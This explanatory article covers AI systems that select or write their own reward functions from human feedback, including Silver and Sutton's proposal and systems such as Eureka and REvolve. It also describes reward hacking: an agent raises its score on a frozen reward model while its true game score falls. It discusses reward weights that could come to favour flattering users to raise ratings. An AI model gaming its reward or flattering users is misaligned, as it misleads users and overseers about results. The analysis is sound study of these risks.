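# AI systems that choose their own objective under human feedback

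## What does it mean for an AI to choose its own objective?

Most AI systems that learn by trial and error pursue a goal that people set beforehand, such as winning a game, keeping a robot upright or raising the number of clicks. In some proposed and existing systems, a procedure inside the system instead selects, combines or writes the quantity that the system maximises, and people's reactions determine whether that choice stands. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and numerical reward), proposed such a system in 2025. This approach is attractive because nobody has to write down in advance exactly what a good outcome is, but the selected quantity may serve people badly even though they approved of it.

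### Policy, reward, feedback and welfare

A fitness assistant can serve as an example. It reads its user's steps, sleep and heart rate from a watch and sends her messages telling her to go for a walk, take a rest day or go to bed earlier. The assistant and its training are imaginary, but real products have this kind of access. Google, for example, sells a coaching service that uses its Gemini models, alongside an app that tracks daily steps, sleep stages and heart rate.

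The assistant is an agent, a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from everything the agent has done and observed so far to probabilities for its next action. In practice the policy is usually a neural network. A reward function scores what happens, and training adjusts the policy to raise the scores. The assistant's objective at any time is the reward function it is maximising at that time.

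Steps, hours of sleep and heartbeats are grounded signals, which are quantities that an instrument measures in the world and that a reward function can include. They are also proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people care about.

Feedback is any signal from people that changes the objective or the policy, such as a star rating, a choice between two plans, a typed complaint or a visible sign of distress. Approval is feedback that expresses liking or endorsement, based on what the person knows at the time. Welfare is how well the person's life goes for her, whether or not she notices or reports it. A user who gives five stars to a punishing running plan on Monday approves of the plan. If the plan has inflamed a tendon by Friday, her welfare has fallen, but her recorded rating is still five stars.

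Some notation helps. Write $F$ for feedback, $W$ for welfare and $r_w$ for a candidate reward function with weights $w$. In the simplest case the candidate is a weighted sum of signals:

$$r_w = w_1 \cdot \text{steps} + w_2 \cdot \text{sleep} + w_3 \cdot \text{heart rate}$$

We can rescale the signals so that 10,000 steps count as 1 and eight hours of sleep count as 1, and set the weight on heart rate to zero for now. An active day has 14,000 steps and five and a half hours of sleep, and a restful day has 7,000 steps and eight hours. Under the weights (1, 0, 0), the active day scores 1.4 and the restful day 0.7. Under (0.2, 0.8, 0), the active day scores 0.83 and the restful day 0.94. If the two weights add up to one, the ranking flips when the weight on steps drops below about 0.31. Changing $w$ can therefore reverse the assistant's advice even when the data stay the same. Real systems may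 have millions of weights inside a neural network, but changing those weights can reverse their advice too.

### Fixed, fitted and selected objectives

In the oldest design, programmers write the reward function and do not change it afterwards. They might set the weights to (1, 0, 0), ship the assistant and let it learn which messages produce the most steps. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) calls this a preprogrammed reward function. The term also covers reward functions learned from data, provided that nothing updates them once the agent is running. The design suits games, which come with a score. Leike and colleagues point out that tasks like answering email or running a business have no score, and that success depends on what the person who wants the work done intends.

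A reward model is one way to get at those intentions. People judge examples of behaviour, a network learns to predict their judgements, and the agent maximises the prediction. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this up to video games and simulated robots. Their raters watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked which clip they preferred, or that the two were equal, or that they could not compare them. Let $\hat r(\sigma)$ be the total reward that the network predicts for a clip $\sigma$. The predicted probability that a rater prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ is then

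$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat r(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat r(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat r(\sigma^2)}}$$

If two clips have equal total predicted reward, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a lead of one unit raises a clip's chance to 73%. Training adjusts $\hat r$ so that these predictions best fit the recorded choices. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random one time in ten, which lowers the 73% to about 71% and limits how much a mistaken choice affects $\hat r$. Meanwhile, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the policy to maximise $\hat r$, the policy's changed behaviour supplied new clips, and judgements of those clips were used to correct $\hat r$.

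The method needed little human effort. Raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and between fifteen minutes and five hours of their time was enough for the agent to learn most of the tasks. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which has no obvious formula, from about an hour of feedback. A company that built the fitness assistant this way would ask people to compare pairs of weeks, fit one $\hat r$ to their answers and train the policy on $\hat r$.

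A system that selects its own objective can still change it after it starts acting. The assistant's candidate objectives are all the settings of $w$, and it pursues one of them. Suppose it starts from (1, 0, 0). Its user walks 14,000 steps a day, sleeps five and a half hours and writes that she is worn out. An upper level of the system treats the complaint as evidence against the current weights and changes them to (0.2, 0.8, 0). A lower level then retrains the policy to maximise the new $r_w$. The user gives feedback on the results of the selection and does not have to know that the weights exist.

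An agent can sometimes do better on a criterion by maximising something other than that criterion. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) shows this with a simulated agent that lived for 75,000 time steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Water earned no fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which put a value on the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst, which the fitness criterion left out. The penalty also had to be about the right size, because reward functions that made quenched thirst very attractive kept the agent well watered but did poorly on fitness. In that experiment the criterion was a formula, and the search could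 run thousands of simulated lives against it. A fitness assistant has only one user, whose life cannot be rerun and who gives feedback only when she chooses to.

The line between fitting an objective and selecting one is blurry. Christiano and colleagues' reward model also changes during training, and adjusting a network's weights is formally a selection from a very large set of candidates. But a system that selects its objective keeps revising it while people use the system, and it chooses among quantities measured in the world, whereas a reward model predicts what a rater would say.

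"Choose", then, means that a procedure picks one candidate over the others, without implying that the machine deliberates or wishes for anything. Philosophers have separately asked whether a machine could adopt final goals of its own, meaning goals that serve no further goal. A familiar argument against this is that a machine that maximises a fixed quantity would avoid replacing that quantity, because the replacement would be a loss by its present standard. One reply is that no machine predicts the results of its actions perfectly, so it could change its goal without foreseeing the change. The fitness assistant example does not settle the question. Its weights change, but the designers' rule that human feedback judges those weights stays fixed. One could call that rule the assistant's real final goal without implying any difference in its behaviour.

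### Ancestors of the idea

In *Learning What to Value*, one of the founding papers, Dewey (2011) objected that a reinforcement learner's goal is to maximise reward, which is not a human goal, and proposed agents he called value learners. A value learner starts without knowing which utility function (a score for a whole course of events) it ought to maximise. It assigns each candidate function a probability based on the evidence, and values a course of events $h$ at $\sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$, the average of the candidates' scores weighted by those probabilities. It then takes the action with the highest expected value. The designers specify what counts as evidence about the right utility function, and the agent uses that evidence to weigh the candidates and choose its actions. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, showed that such an agent may have reason to steer its own learning.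 Singh and colleagues contributed the idea of searching over reward functions and judging them by a separate criterion. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, described this as a search for good policies nested within a search for good reward. Reward modelling, Leike and colleagues' name for the approach of the 2017 experiments, contributed the separation between learning what to achieve, from human feedback, and learning how to achieve it, by reinforcement learning.

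Reward modelling has since become ordinary. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) treats fitting a reward model to each user and then maximising it as the conventional method that new ones have to beat. Researchers also now formulate the problem explicitly with two levels. In *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026), an outer level adjusts the parameters of the reward function to match preferences, and an inner level trains a policy for the resulting reward function. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same formulation to a language model that learns to write cheerful tweets. The preferences in the Hypergradient experiments came from a script that always picked the stretch of behaviour with the higher true score, so those results concern the mathematics of the two levels and provide little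 evidence about people.

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes a system closer to Dewey's value learner. The system maintains a probability distribution over the user's hidden reward function. It runs one policy, asks the user to compare the outcome with an earlier one, updates the distribution, and picks its next policy partly for what it could learn from the next comparison. A fitness assistant that worked this way would sometimes suggest an unusual week of exercise to learn from the user's reaction.

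### Where the objective and the user's interests come apart

Feedback $F$ may differ from welfare $W$, even when the user is sincere and the assistant understands her correctly. Suppose she loves the badge she gets for each streak of active days, and she trains on a sore tendon to keep her streak going. She rates the assistant highly, but she is worse off.

The reward function $r_w$ may differ from what $F$ was meant to convey. When the user writes that she is worn out, she may be complaining about reminders that arrive at eleven at night, but the assistant shifts weight from steps to sleep and keeps sending them. If she writes that her knee hurts, no weighting of steps, sleep and heart rate can express that. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term goal misspecification for goals that can be read in several ways, so that an AI may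 pursue one its designers did not intend.

A small error of this sort can grow during training. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment with Atari games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model rose while its actual game score fell sharply. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback throughout training kept their agents from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, which supports keeping objectives open to correction. But the researchers could see the failure because an Atari game displays the true score, and the fitness assistant has no such display.

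Finally, the policy may pursue something other than $r_w$. Suppose the assistant was trained on office workers, who slept better on days when they walked more. A policy that simply encouraged walking would have scored well on a reward function that valued sleep. The same policy may urge a nurse on night shifts to go for a walk when she should be in bed, even though $r_w$ is sound. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where a system behaves as intended in training and testing but not in use. *Reward Function Design*, a forum post, describes one way it can happen. Many agents judge their plans by a learned estimate of future reward, not by the reward function itself. Training brings the estimate closer to the reward function, but only for situations like those in training. Leike and colleagues use a broader term, the reward-result gap, which also covers causes such as too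 little exploration or training that stalled early.

All of this fits into one inequality. Put $W$, $F$ and $r_w$ on a common scale, let each stand for its total over some period, and read $F$ as the score the user's feedback would give if the system understood it fully. Averaging over what happens when the policy runs,

$$\mathbb{E}[W] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[r_w] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\,|r_w - F| \;-\; \mathbb{E}\,|F - W|$$

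Everitt and Hutter proved a version with one subtracted term, in which an agent's value to its designer is at least its score on its own objective minus the expected difference between its objective and the designer's. The line above replaces the designer's preferences with welfare and splits the difference into two terms, one between the agent's objective and $F$ and the other between $F$ and welfare. A policy that pursues something other than the agent's objective lowers $\mathbb{E}[r_w]$, a misread complaint increases the middle term, and misplaced approval increases the last.

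The inequality gives only a lower bound, and errors can cancel. Everitt and Hutter remark that the badly aligned systems of their day often did useful work anyway, because their limited ability kept them from pushing their reward functions to extremes. They expected this protection to fade as systems improved. The terms also differ in how easy they are to check. The assistant's records contain $r_w$ and what the user said, so a patient engineer could compare the two. The records don't contain $W$, so someone has to estimate the last term from other evidence, such as a medical examination or how the user later fares.

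## How would human feedback select the objective?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), a preprint of a book chapter, Silver and Sutton argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, and should take their rewards from those consequences too. Most of the paper is about how such systems could become more capable than people. Silver and Sutton describe how to select an objective in a few paragraphs, without formulas, and present this as a sketch of one approach that may work.

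### Judging results instead of plans

Silver and Sutton object that people usually judge an AI system's work too early. When a company trains a language model, an expert typically scores an answer or compares several before anyone has acted on them, which Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement. A personal trainer who scores the fitness assistant's plan after reading it is prejudging it, because she cannot yet know how the user will sleep next month.

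Prejudgement, they argue, usually limits how well the policy can perform. If $J(a)$ is the expert's score for a plan $a$ and $G(a)$ is how well the plan turns out, training on $J$ pushes the policy towards the plan with the highest $J$. When the expert underrates the plan with the highest $G$, training pushes the policy away from it, and a better learning algorithm doesn't help. For example, two short naps might do more for a nurse on night shifts than anything the trainer knows of. If the trainer disapproves of naps, an assistant that learns from the trainer's scores will learn not to recommend them.

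The evidence for this comes largely from games and mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and found strategies that changed how people play both games. The company's AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with proof-checking software. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The rules of chess determine who has won, and software can check whether a formal proof is valid, but there is no equally definite test of whether a user has become healthier. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier reinforcement learners never moved from simulations with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones.

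The ceiling also depends on what the human judge sees. The raters in Christiano and colleagues' backflip experiment saw the robot's movements rather than a plan for them. The argument is strongest when the judge sees only a proposal and its effects come later, as with a diet, a drug or a scientific experiment.

The proposal uses grounded signals instead of prejudgement. Silver and Sutton list dozens, including costs, error rates, exam results, sales, crop yields and likes. An agent searching for a stronger material could use the tensile strength that a simulator reports, and one meant to slow global warming could use measured carbon dioxide. People can also supply grounded signals by reporting results after the fact, such as whether a cake tasted good, how tired a workout left them, how much their head hurts or how satisfied they are with last week's plan.

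### From signals to a reward

A designer could pick one signal and build an agent to maximise it. Silver, Sutton and two colleagues suggested in 2021 that this might be enough to produce broad intelligence, since reaching even a simple goal in a complicated world can take many skills. But people want to direct a general-purpose assistant towards their own goals, and an agent built to maximise step counts is of little use to someone who wants to learn Spanish.

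Silver and Sutton therefore propose a reward that changes with the user's goal. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and with the environment, and puts out a single number, the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might return some function of her heart rate, sleep and steps. If she asks for help with Spanish, it might return her exam results. Write $x_t$ for the signals measured at time $t$ and $u_t$ for what has passed between user and agent up to then, including her stated goal. The reward is then

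$$r_w(x_t, u_t),$$

where $w$ stands for all the weights in the network. The weighted sum of steps, sleep and heart rate is a very simple case, which ignores $u_t$. A network can do more than such a sum. It could make extra steps worth less after a bad night, for instance, or drop steps altogether when the user turns to Spanish.

The network must connect the words "improve my fitness" with heart rate before it gets any feedback from this user. Silver and Sutton do not explain how it would learn this. The paper allows a small amount of human data, and a network trained on human writing could probably make the connection, since people have written a lot about exercise and health.

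The policy then learns to earn this reward, partly by trial and error and partly by planning. For planning, the paper suggests a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what would follow from each action. Before recommending a gym or a health podcast, a health assistant could predict how the user's heart rate and sleep would change and what she would say next.

### Two levels of optimisation

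While the agent learns, users give feedback, such as how satisfied they are, and the system uses it to adjust the reward network. Silver and Sutton describe the arrangement as a bi-level optimisation, with user feedback as the goal at the top and grounded signals as the goal at the bottom. In symbols, the lower level finds the policy that earns the most reward under the current weights,

$$\pi_w \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_w(x_t, u_t)\Big],$$

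and the upper level looks for the weights whose policy brings the best feedback,

$$w^{*} \in \arg\max_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[F \mid \pi_w\big].$$

Here $T$ is the length of the period, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over possible outcomes, and $\arg\max$ gives the value that makes the expression after it largest. The weights affect $F$ only through the behaviour they produce, so two settings of $w$ that lead to the same behaviour get the same feedback.

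The split saves human effort. A watch that logs heart rate once a minute produces 10,080 readings a week, while the user may give one rating. The lower level learns from the readings and the upper level from the rating. Silver and Sutton mean this when they say that a little human data could support a lot of autonomous learning.

The formulas simplify how a real system would work by assuming that the lower level finishes its work before the upper level changes anything. In the paper, feedback arrives while the agent is still learning, so a bad rating could mean that the weights are wrong or that the policy hasn't yet learned to do well on them. In the second case, changing the weights would be a mistake and would also give the policy a new target to learn.

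### One update, worked through

Suppose the fitness assistant can choose between two weekly plans. It scores each plan out of ten on steps, sleep and heart rate, where higher is better. The user rates her satisfaction out of ten after a week on a plan.

| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Heart rate | Reward under (1, 0, 0) | Reward under (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
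| Intense | 10 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 6.5 | 4 |

The assistant starts with the weights (1, 0, 0), which count only steps. The lower level picks the intense plan over the moderate one, 10 to 6, and after a week the user reports a satisfaction of 4. The upper level then tries (0.5, 0.5, 0). The lower level now picks the moderate plan, 7 to 6.5, and the user reports 8. The system keeps the new weights because 8 is higher than 4, so nobody has to tell the assistant that sleep matters or how much.

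The update depended on which weights the upper level happened to try. Equal weights on all three signals seem at least as sensible as (0.5, 0.5, 0), but with them the intense plan scores 7 and the moderate plan about 6.7. The system would have chosen the intense plan, the user would have spent another week on a plan she disliked, and the system would have learned only that these weights were no better than the last ones.

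Her rating of 8 also leaves many possible weights. If the weights on steps and sleep add up to one and heart rate counts for nothing, every weight on steps below 5/9, or about 0.56, selects the moderate plan, so her feedback fits both 0.5 and 0.1. The choice between them matters when a new option appears, such as a rest plan that scores 2 on steps and 10 on sleep. With a weight of 0.5 on steps, the rest plan scores 6 overall and loses to the moderate plan's 7, but with a weight of 0.1 it scores 9.2 and beats the moderate plan's 7.8. The same feedback is therefore consistent with opposite advice about a plan the user has never tried, and only more feedback could decide between them.

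### Feedback as the only real reward

In a footnote, Silver and Sutton suggest that human feedback could instead be seen as the agent's one overall reward, and the selected reward function as an intrinsic reward, which the agent constructs for itself because pursuing it helps with the overall one. The thirst penalty in Singh and colleagues' experiment worked this way. On this reading, $r_w$ is a tool for raising $F$, whereas on the plainer reading, $r_w$ is the agent's objective and people use $F$ to correct it.

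The paper treats these as two descriptions of one system, but they set different standards for the weights. If $r_w$ is meant to express what the user cares about, a weight of zero on steps is an error whenever she cares about steps. If $r_w$ is a tool, any weights that lead to behaviour she rates highly are acceptable. Suppose the assistant sometimes picks the lower-scoring plan in order to explore, with odds that follow the formula Christiano and colleagues used for their raters. Under (0.5, 0.5, 0), it picks the moderate plan 62% of the time, and her average satisfaction is about 6.5. Under (0, 1, 0), those figures rise to more than 99% and almost 8. An upper level that simply raised $F$ would therefore cut the weight on steps to zero, even for a user who values steps and sleep equally. Once the rest plan became available, those weights would favour it, 10 to 8.

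The readings also differ over how far the agent may go to get good feedback. Write $J_F(\pi)$ for the average feedback that a policy $\pi$ receives. Then

$$\max_{w}\, J_F(\pi_w) \;\le\; \max_{\pi}\, J_F(\pi).$$

The left side is the best feedback the system can get by choosing a reward function and maximising it, and the right side is the best feedback any policy could get. The two are equal if maximising some candidate reward function produces a policy that gets the best possible feedback. If the reward depends only on steps, sleep and heart rate, the assistant gets no reward for flattering the user before she fills in her rating, unless flattery also improves one of those signals. But the proposed reward network also takes in conversations with the user, so some setting of its weights might reward flattery, and the upper level would favour that setting if it raised ratings. This would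 be a success if feedback is regarded as the overall reward, but a fault if it is regarded as a correction.

Treating feedback as the overall reward can also make an agent more careful. Suppose the world model predicts that the user will hate next week's plan, although $r_w$ gives the plan a high score. An agent that maximises $r_w$ carries out the plan, and the weights change only after the user complains, whereas an agent that maximises expected feedback drops the plan straight away.

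Either way, satisfaction decides which objective the system keeps, so the user's judgment still partly limits what the system can achieve. She rates a plan after living with it, so she can reward a good result that no expert foresaw, but not a benefit that she never notices or one that arrives years after the rating. For example, her rating of 4 would have ruled out the intense plan even if it would have prevented a heart attack at seventy.

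### The safety case

Silver and Sutton admit that their approach has risks, because agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to step in, and agents that think less like humans may be harder to interpret. But they argue that learning from experience also has safety benefits.

One benefit is that an agent that keeps learning can adapt when hardware fails or a pandemic changes how people live, whereas a fixed system may go on as before. It could also recognise that its behaviour is causing concern, dissatisfaction or distress, and change it. In the two-level scheme, however, recognising distress isn't enough to make the policy respond to it. Under the weights (1, 0, 0), an assistant that detects an exhausted user is rewarded for easing off only if exhaustion will reduce the number of steps. Distress matters in itself only if the reward function already penalises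 it, or if the upper level treats it as feedback and changes the weights.

Silver and Sutton make the larger claim that people can often correct a bad reward function by trial and error. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible uses up everything on Earth to do it. They reply that signs of human concern could change the machine's reward function before it got that far. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when they see someone gaming the system or neglecting long-term wellbeing.

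This is an advantage over a machine whose goal nobody can change. A manager who pays staff by the number of calls they answer, and finds them hanging up on customers, can change the bonus scheme next month. But the manager has to find out about the hang-ups, have a better measure available, and be able to impose it on staff who may prefer the old one. A paperclip machine would also have to do its early damage slowly and visibly enough for people to react, and the damage would have to be small enough for them to survive. The paper claims only that correction will often be possible, with "no guarantee of perfect alignment", just as there is none when people set goals for each other.

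The remaining benefit is that learning from physical experience takes time, which Silver and Sutton suggest may limit how fast AI systems improve themselves. An AI system may design a drug quickly, but the trials can't finish overnight. This limit would not apply to learning inside a computer, which is how AlphaProof got its hundred million proofs. The delay would also slow the upper level. If a training plan takes six months to damage a knee, the feedback that should change the weights also arrives six months late.

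### Whose feedback, and how often

The sketch's term "the user" suits a fitness assistant, but it is much less clear who the user would be in the paper's example of an agent that tries to reduce carbon dioxide. The scientists who run the agent might be pleased with its progress while people living near its experiments are not. In the paperclip example, a factory owner could likewise be delighted with the machine for a long time, so other people would probably have to raise the alarm, and the upper level would have to count their concern even though they aren't users.

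When several people give feedback, the system needs a rule for resolving disagreements, and Silver and Sutton do not give one. Suppose the fitness user plays for a football team, and her coach rates the moderate plan 5 and the intense plan 9, while she rates them 8 and 4. Both plans average 6.5, so averaging cannot decide between them. A rule that compares each plan's lowest rating selects the moderate plan, because its lowest rating is 5 and the intense plan's is 4. A rule that gives the coach's ratings slightly more weight selects the intense plan. The rule therefore determines which reward function the system uses, and someone has to choose that rule outside the two-level process.

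The timing of ratings can affect the choice just as much. The user might rate the intense plan 9 after enjoying the first day, then rate the whole week 4. A system that asked for ratings daily could commit to the intense plan on the first evening. One that asked monthly would detect slower effects but would learn from only twelve ratings a year.

Ratings also vary for reasons unrelated to the plan, such as work, weather or a cold. Suppose her ratings have a standard deviation of two points from week to week, and two plans truly differ by one point. The difference between their average ratings reaches twice its standard error only after 32 weeks on each plan, or 64 weeks in all. The gap between 8 and 4 in the worked update is easier to detect, but most choices between reward functions would be closer than that. A company could detect small differences sooner by pooling the ratings of thousands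 of users. It would then select the reward function that suits users on average, and a user with a bad knee or night shifts would lose some of the personal tailoring that the proposal is meant to provide.

### Silver's company

Silver has since left Google DeepMind to build this kind of learner himself. Fortune (2026) reported his departure in January, along with his plans for Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up in London. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026). Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, is among the investors. Silver's stated aim is an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge" (The Decoder, *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*).

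The published accounts give more detail about how the system will learn than about what will reward it. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, who are investors, write that the 2025 paper is the company's guide. They describe an agent that starts without pre-training or human data and learns "in a world built to teach it", but they do not explain who will choose its rewards or whether human feedback will revise them. Kahn describes reinforcement learning in general as maximising a reward set by the person training the model. This description does not establish whether Ineffable will fix its rewards in advance or let feedback select them.

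Starting without human data fits the two-level scheme, since people could start giving feedback once the agent had learned the basics. But it would make the reward network's task harder, because a network that has never seen human language can't connect "improve my fitness" with heart rate until someone teaches it to. If the world built to teach the agent is simulated, physical time would hardly act as a brake there. Kahn also reports that Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement-learning algorithms. He reads the hire as a sign that the company will automate some of its own research, which would weaken the brake further.

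*The Superlearner*, an April 2026 account by Index Ventures, another investor, offers a general assurance about safety. The firm questioned Silver closely about governance, culture and his long-term plans, and says his sense of responsibility was essential to its decision to invest, but it does not report his answers. The idea may not be tested for some time. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI companies, gives February 2028 as its median date for Ineffable's first public result, paper or demonstration, and thinks the setting will most likely be games or simulated environments.

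## Where do AI systems already choose or write their objectives?

Systems that write or select their own reward functions already exist, mostly in robot simulators and video games, and Google uses one at YouTube. In most, a large language model writes the candidate reward functions as short programs. The systems differ mainly in whether the choice among candidates depends on a score that researchers wrote beforehand, people's comparisons, another model's judgement or users' behaviour.

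### Selection by a task score

Later work on simulated robots followed the method in *Eureka* (2023). A language model receives a description of the task and the environment's code, then writes a batch of reward functions. Researchers supply a fitness function that scores how well each one works. The best reward function goes back into the model's instructions with a summary of its results, and the model writes the next batch. This is close to Singh and colleagues' search over reward functions, except that a language model writes the candidates.

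Anyone who uses Eureka must already have a formula that measures success. A separate reward function is still useful because the formula often gives the learner too little feedback. If a robot hand scores 1 for opening a door and 0 otherwise, it may fail thousands of times without learning which attempts came close. A written reward function can give partial credit for reaching the handle.

*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for a reward function without human intervention, using a tree in which each node holds a reward function and the result of training on it. The system picks a promising node and has a language model change its reward function, for example by adding a component, adjusting the weights or borrowing from a successful function elsewhere in the tree. It then trains a policy and records the task score. To pick a node, the system combines these scores with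 a bonus for branches it has explored less and the language model's own estimate of how likely the reward function is to produce an expert-level policy. The estimate matters most early in the search, when nearly every score may be zero.

RF-Agent did well on 17 simulated control tasks. For seven of them, Gao and colleagues used a scale on which 0 is the result of training directly on the task score and 1 is the result of training on a reward function written by human experts. When GPT-4o wrote 80 reward functions per task, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 and Eureka 2.00. But one task, opening a cabinet with a robot arm, inflates both averages. Training on the experts' reward scored only 0.11 on that task and training on the task score 0.04, so RF-Agent's 0.79 becomes 10.7 on the scale. Without the cabinet task, the averages are about 1.34 and 1.19, so RF-Agent still beat the experts, but by much less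 than its 2.68 average suggests.

### People compare the results

Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) objected that a good fitness function can be as hard to write as a good reward function. For example, most people can recognise good driving, but few could define it in code. *REvolve* therefore replaced the fitness function with human judges.

In one system, GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions per generation for each of three simulated tasks: driving a car, running as a humanoid and opening a door with a robot hand. The system trained a policy on each reward function. Ten evaluators compared 20 pairs of videos each, choosing the better clip and ticking boxes for what they liked or wanted improved. The system converted their choices into Elo ratings, the scores used to rank chess players. It kept a new reward function if its policy scored at least its group's average. GPT-4 wrote each function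 in the next generation by altering one surviving function or combining two, with the evaluators' feedback in its instructions. Seven generations take 1,400 human comparisons per task.

A new group of evaluators compared the final drivers. REvolve's best policy had an Elo rating of 1575, just below an expert human driver at 1586. A policy trained on an expert-written reward function was rated 1397. Under the usual Elo formula, that 178-point gap means evaluators would prefer REvolve's driver to this policy about 74% of the time. But a version of REvolve that used a hand-written fitness function instead of human judges reached 1529. Most of the gain over the expert-written reward therefore came from the search, and human selection added less.

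Some of the evidence is weak. Hazra and colleagues ran only two random seeds because each generation of driving policies took about 50 hours to train on 16 processors. When they trained new policies with the winning reward function in heavier traffic, the policies lasted an average of 135 of 1,000 steps, while the human driver completed all 1,000. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the agent's vision failed to detect oncoming cars, a problem that even a good reward function would not have fixed.

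### The Gran Turismo system

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, wanted to rely less on human judgement. Most of them worked at Sony AI, which had already built GT Sophy, an agent that outraces top human players of the Gran Turismo video game. Experts had refined GT Sophy's reward function over a long period. The team gave their automated reward-design system a one-line instruction to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

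In each round, GPT-4o writes ten reward functions. It receives the names and descriptions of the variables that the game outputs, but not the game's code. Each reward function is a weighted sum of components, such as progress along the track and a penalty for collisions, and GPT-4o also sets the weights.

A filter then discards five of the ten before any training. It draws on stored preferences, which are earlier judgements about which of two stretches of driving was better. For every stored pair, the filter checks whether the new reward function gives the preferred stretch a higher average reward. A function that agrees with $P$ of $n$ stored judgements gets a score of

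$$\sigma = \frac{2P - n}{n},$$

which is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Agreement on 16 pairs out of 20 gives 0.6. The system keeps the five reward functions with the highest scores and trains an agent on each.

Next, GPT-4.1 chooses between the agents in each of the ten possible pairs, using up to three minutes of video per agent and data that the game records. The system ranks the agents from these choices with the same kind of formula that Christiano and colleagues used for their raters' choices, and adds the new choices to the stored preferences.

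Finally, a person watches the top-ranked agent and writes comments. GPT-4o receives the comments, that agent's reward function and its training record, and writes ten new reward functions. Four rounds produce 40 reward functions and 20 trained agents, and the person comments on at most four of those agents.

Ma and colleagues ran the whole procedure ten times. They compared it with a simpler version that wrote one reward function per round and a closed-loop version in which a language model wrote the comments. The finished agents started last in races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. They counted an agent as valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

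| Version | Valid agents | Agents that beat GT Sophy | Best agent's average distance from the leading car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward function per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| Full system, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |

GT Sophy's own distance was 318 metres, compared with 549 for a human expert from the top 5% of players. With only ten runs of each version, the difference between three winners and one could easily be luck, but the difference between ten valid agents and three is much less likely to be. The instruction had asked for sportsmanship from the start, yet most of the agents developed without human comments broke the limits on collisions or leaving the track. One of the researchers made the comments, so an ordinary player's comments might have helped less.

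The automated judge, GPT-4.1, did fairly well. It agreed with people familiar with the game 74% of the time, while those people agreed with one another 79% of the time. Its agreement fell to 63% when it had only the video, without the game's data. The filter probably contributed little, because Ma and colleagues found that it predicted the better agent reliably only with about 100 stored preferences. A run collects ten per round, so even the last round had only 30.

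The candidates also resembled one another. All 200 reward functions that Ma and colleagues analysed included collisions, track limits and forward progress. Once the researchers adjusted the weights, the functions correlated almost perfectly with the best one, so they had differed mostly in their weights. Despite this correlation, an agent retrained on one of the adjusted functions behaved differently, finishing in better places but colliding more.

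### Models as judges

*Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RE-GoT, a system that writes and revises reward functions without human feedback. GPT-4o breaks a household task into stages and writes reward functions for the stages that a robot has to learn by practice. After training, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reviews videos of the simulated robot, describes what went wrong and suggests changes, and GPT-4o then revises the reward functions. Yao and colleagues also call their method bi-level, with Gemini providing the upper-level feedback.

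The average success rate on ten tasks was about 42% with reward functions from RoboGen, an earlier system, and 75% with those from RE-GoT. On four tasks from another benchmark, RE-GoT averaged 94%. The robot picked up a cube in 29% of attempts when trained with a reward function written by experts, and in 86% when trained with RE-GoT's. On one task, opening a cabinet drawer, the success rate fell as training went on, and Yao and colleagues suspect that Gemini misread the videos.

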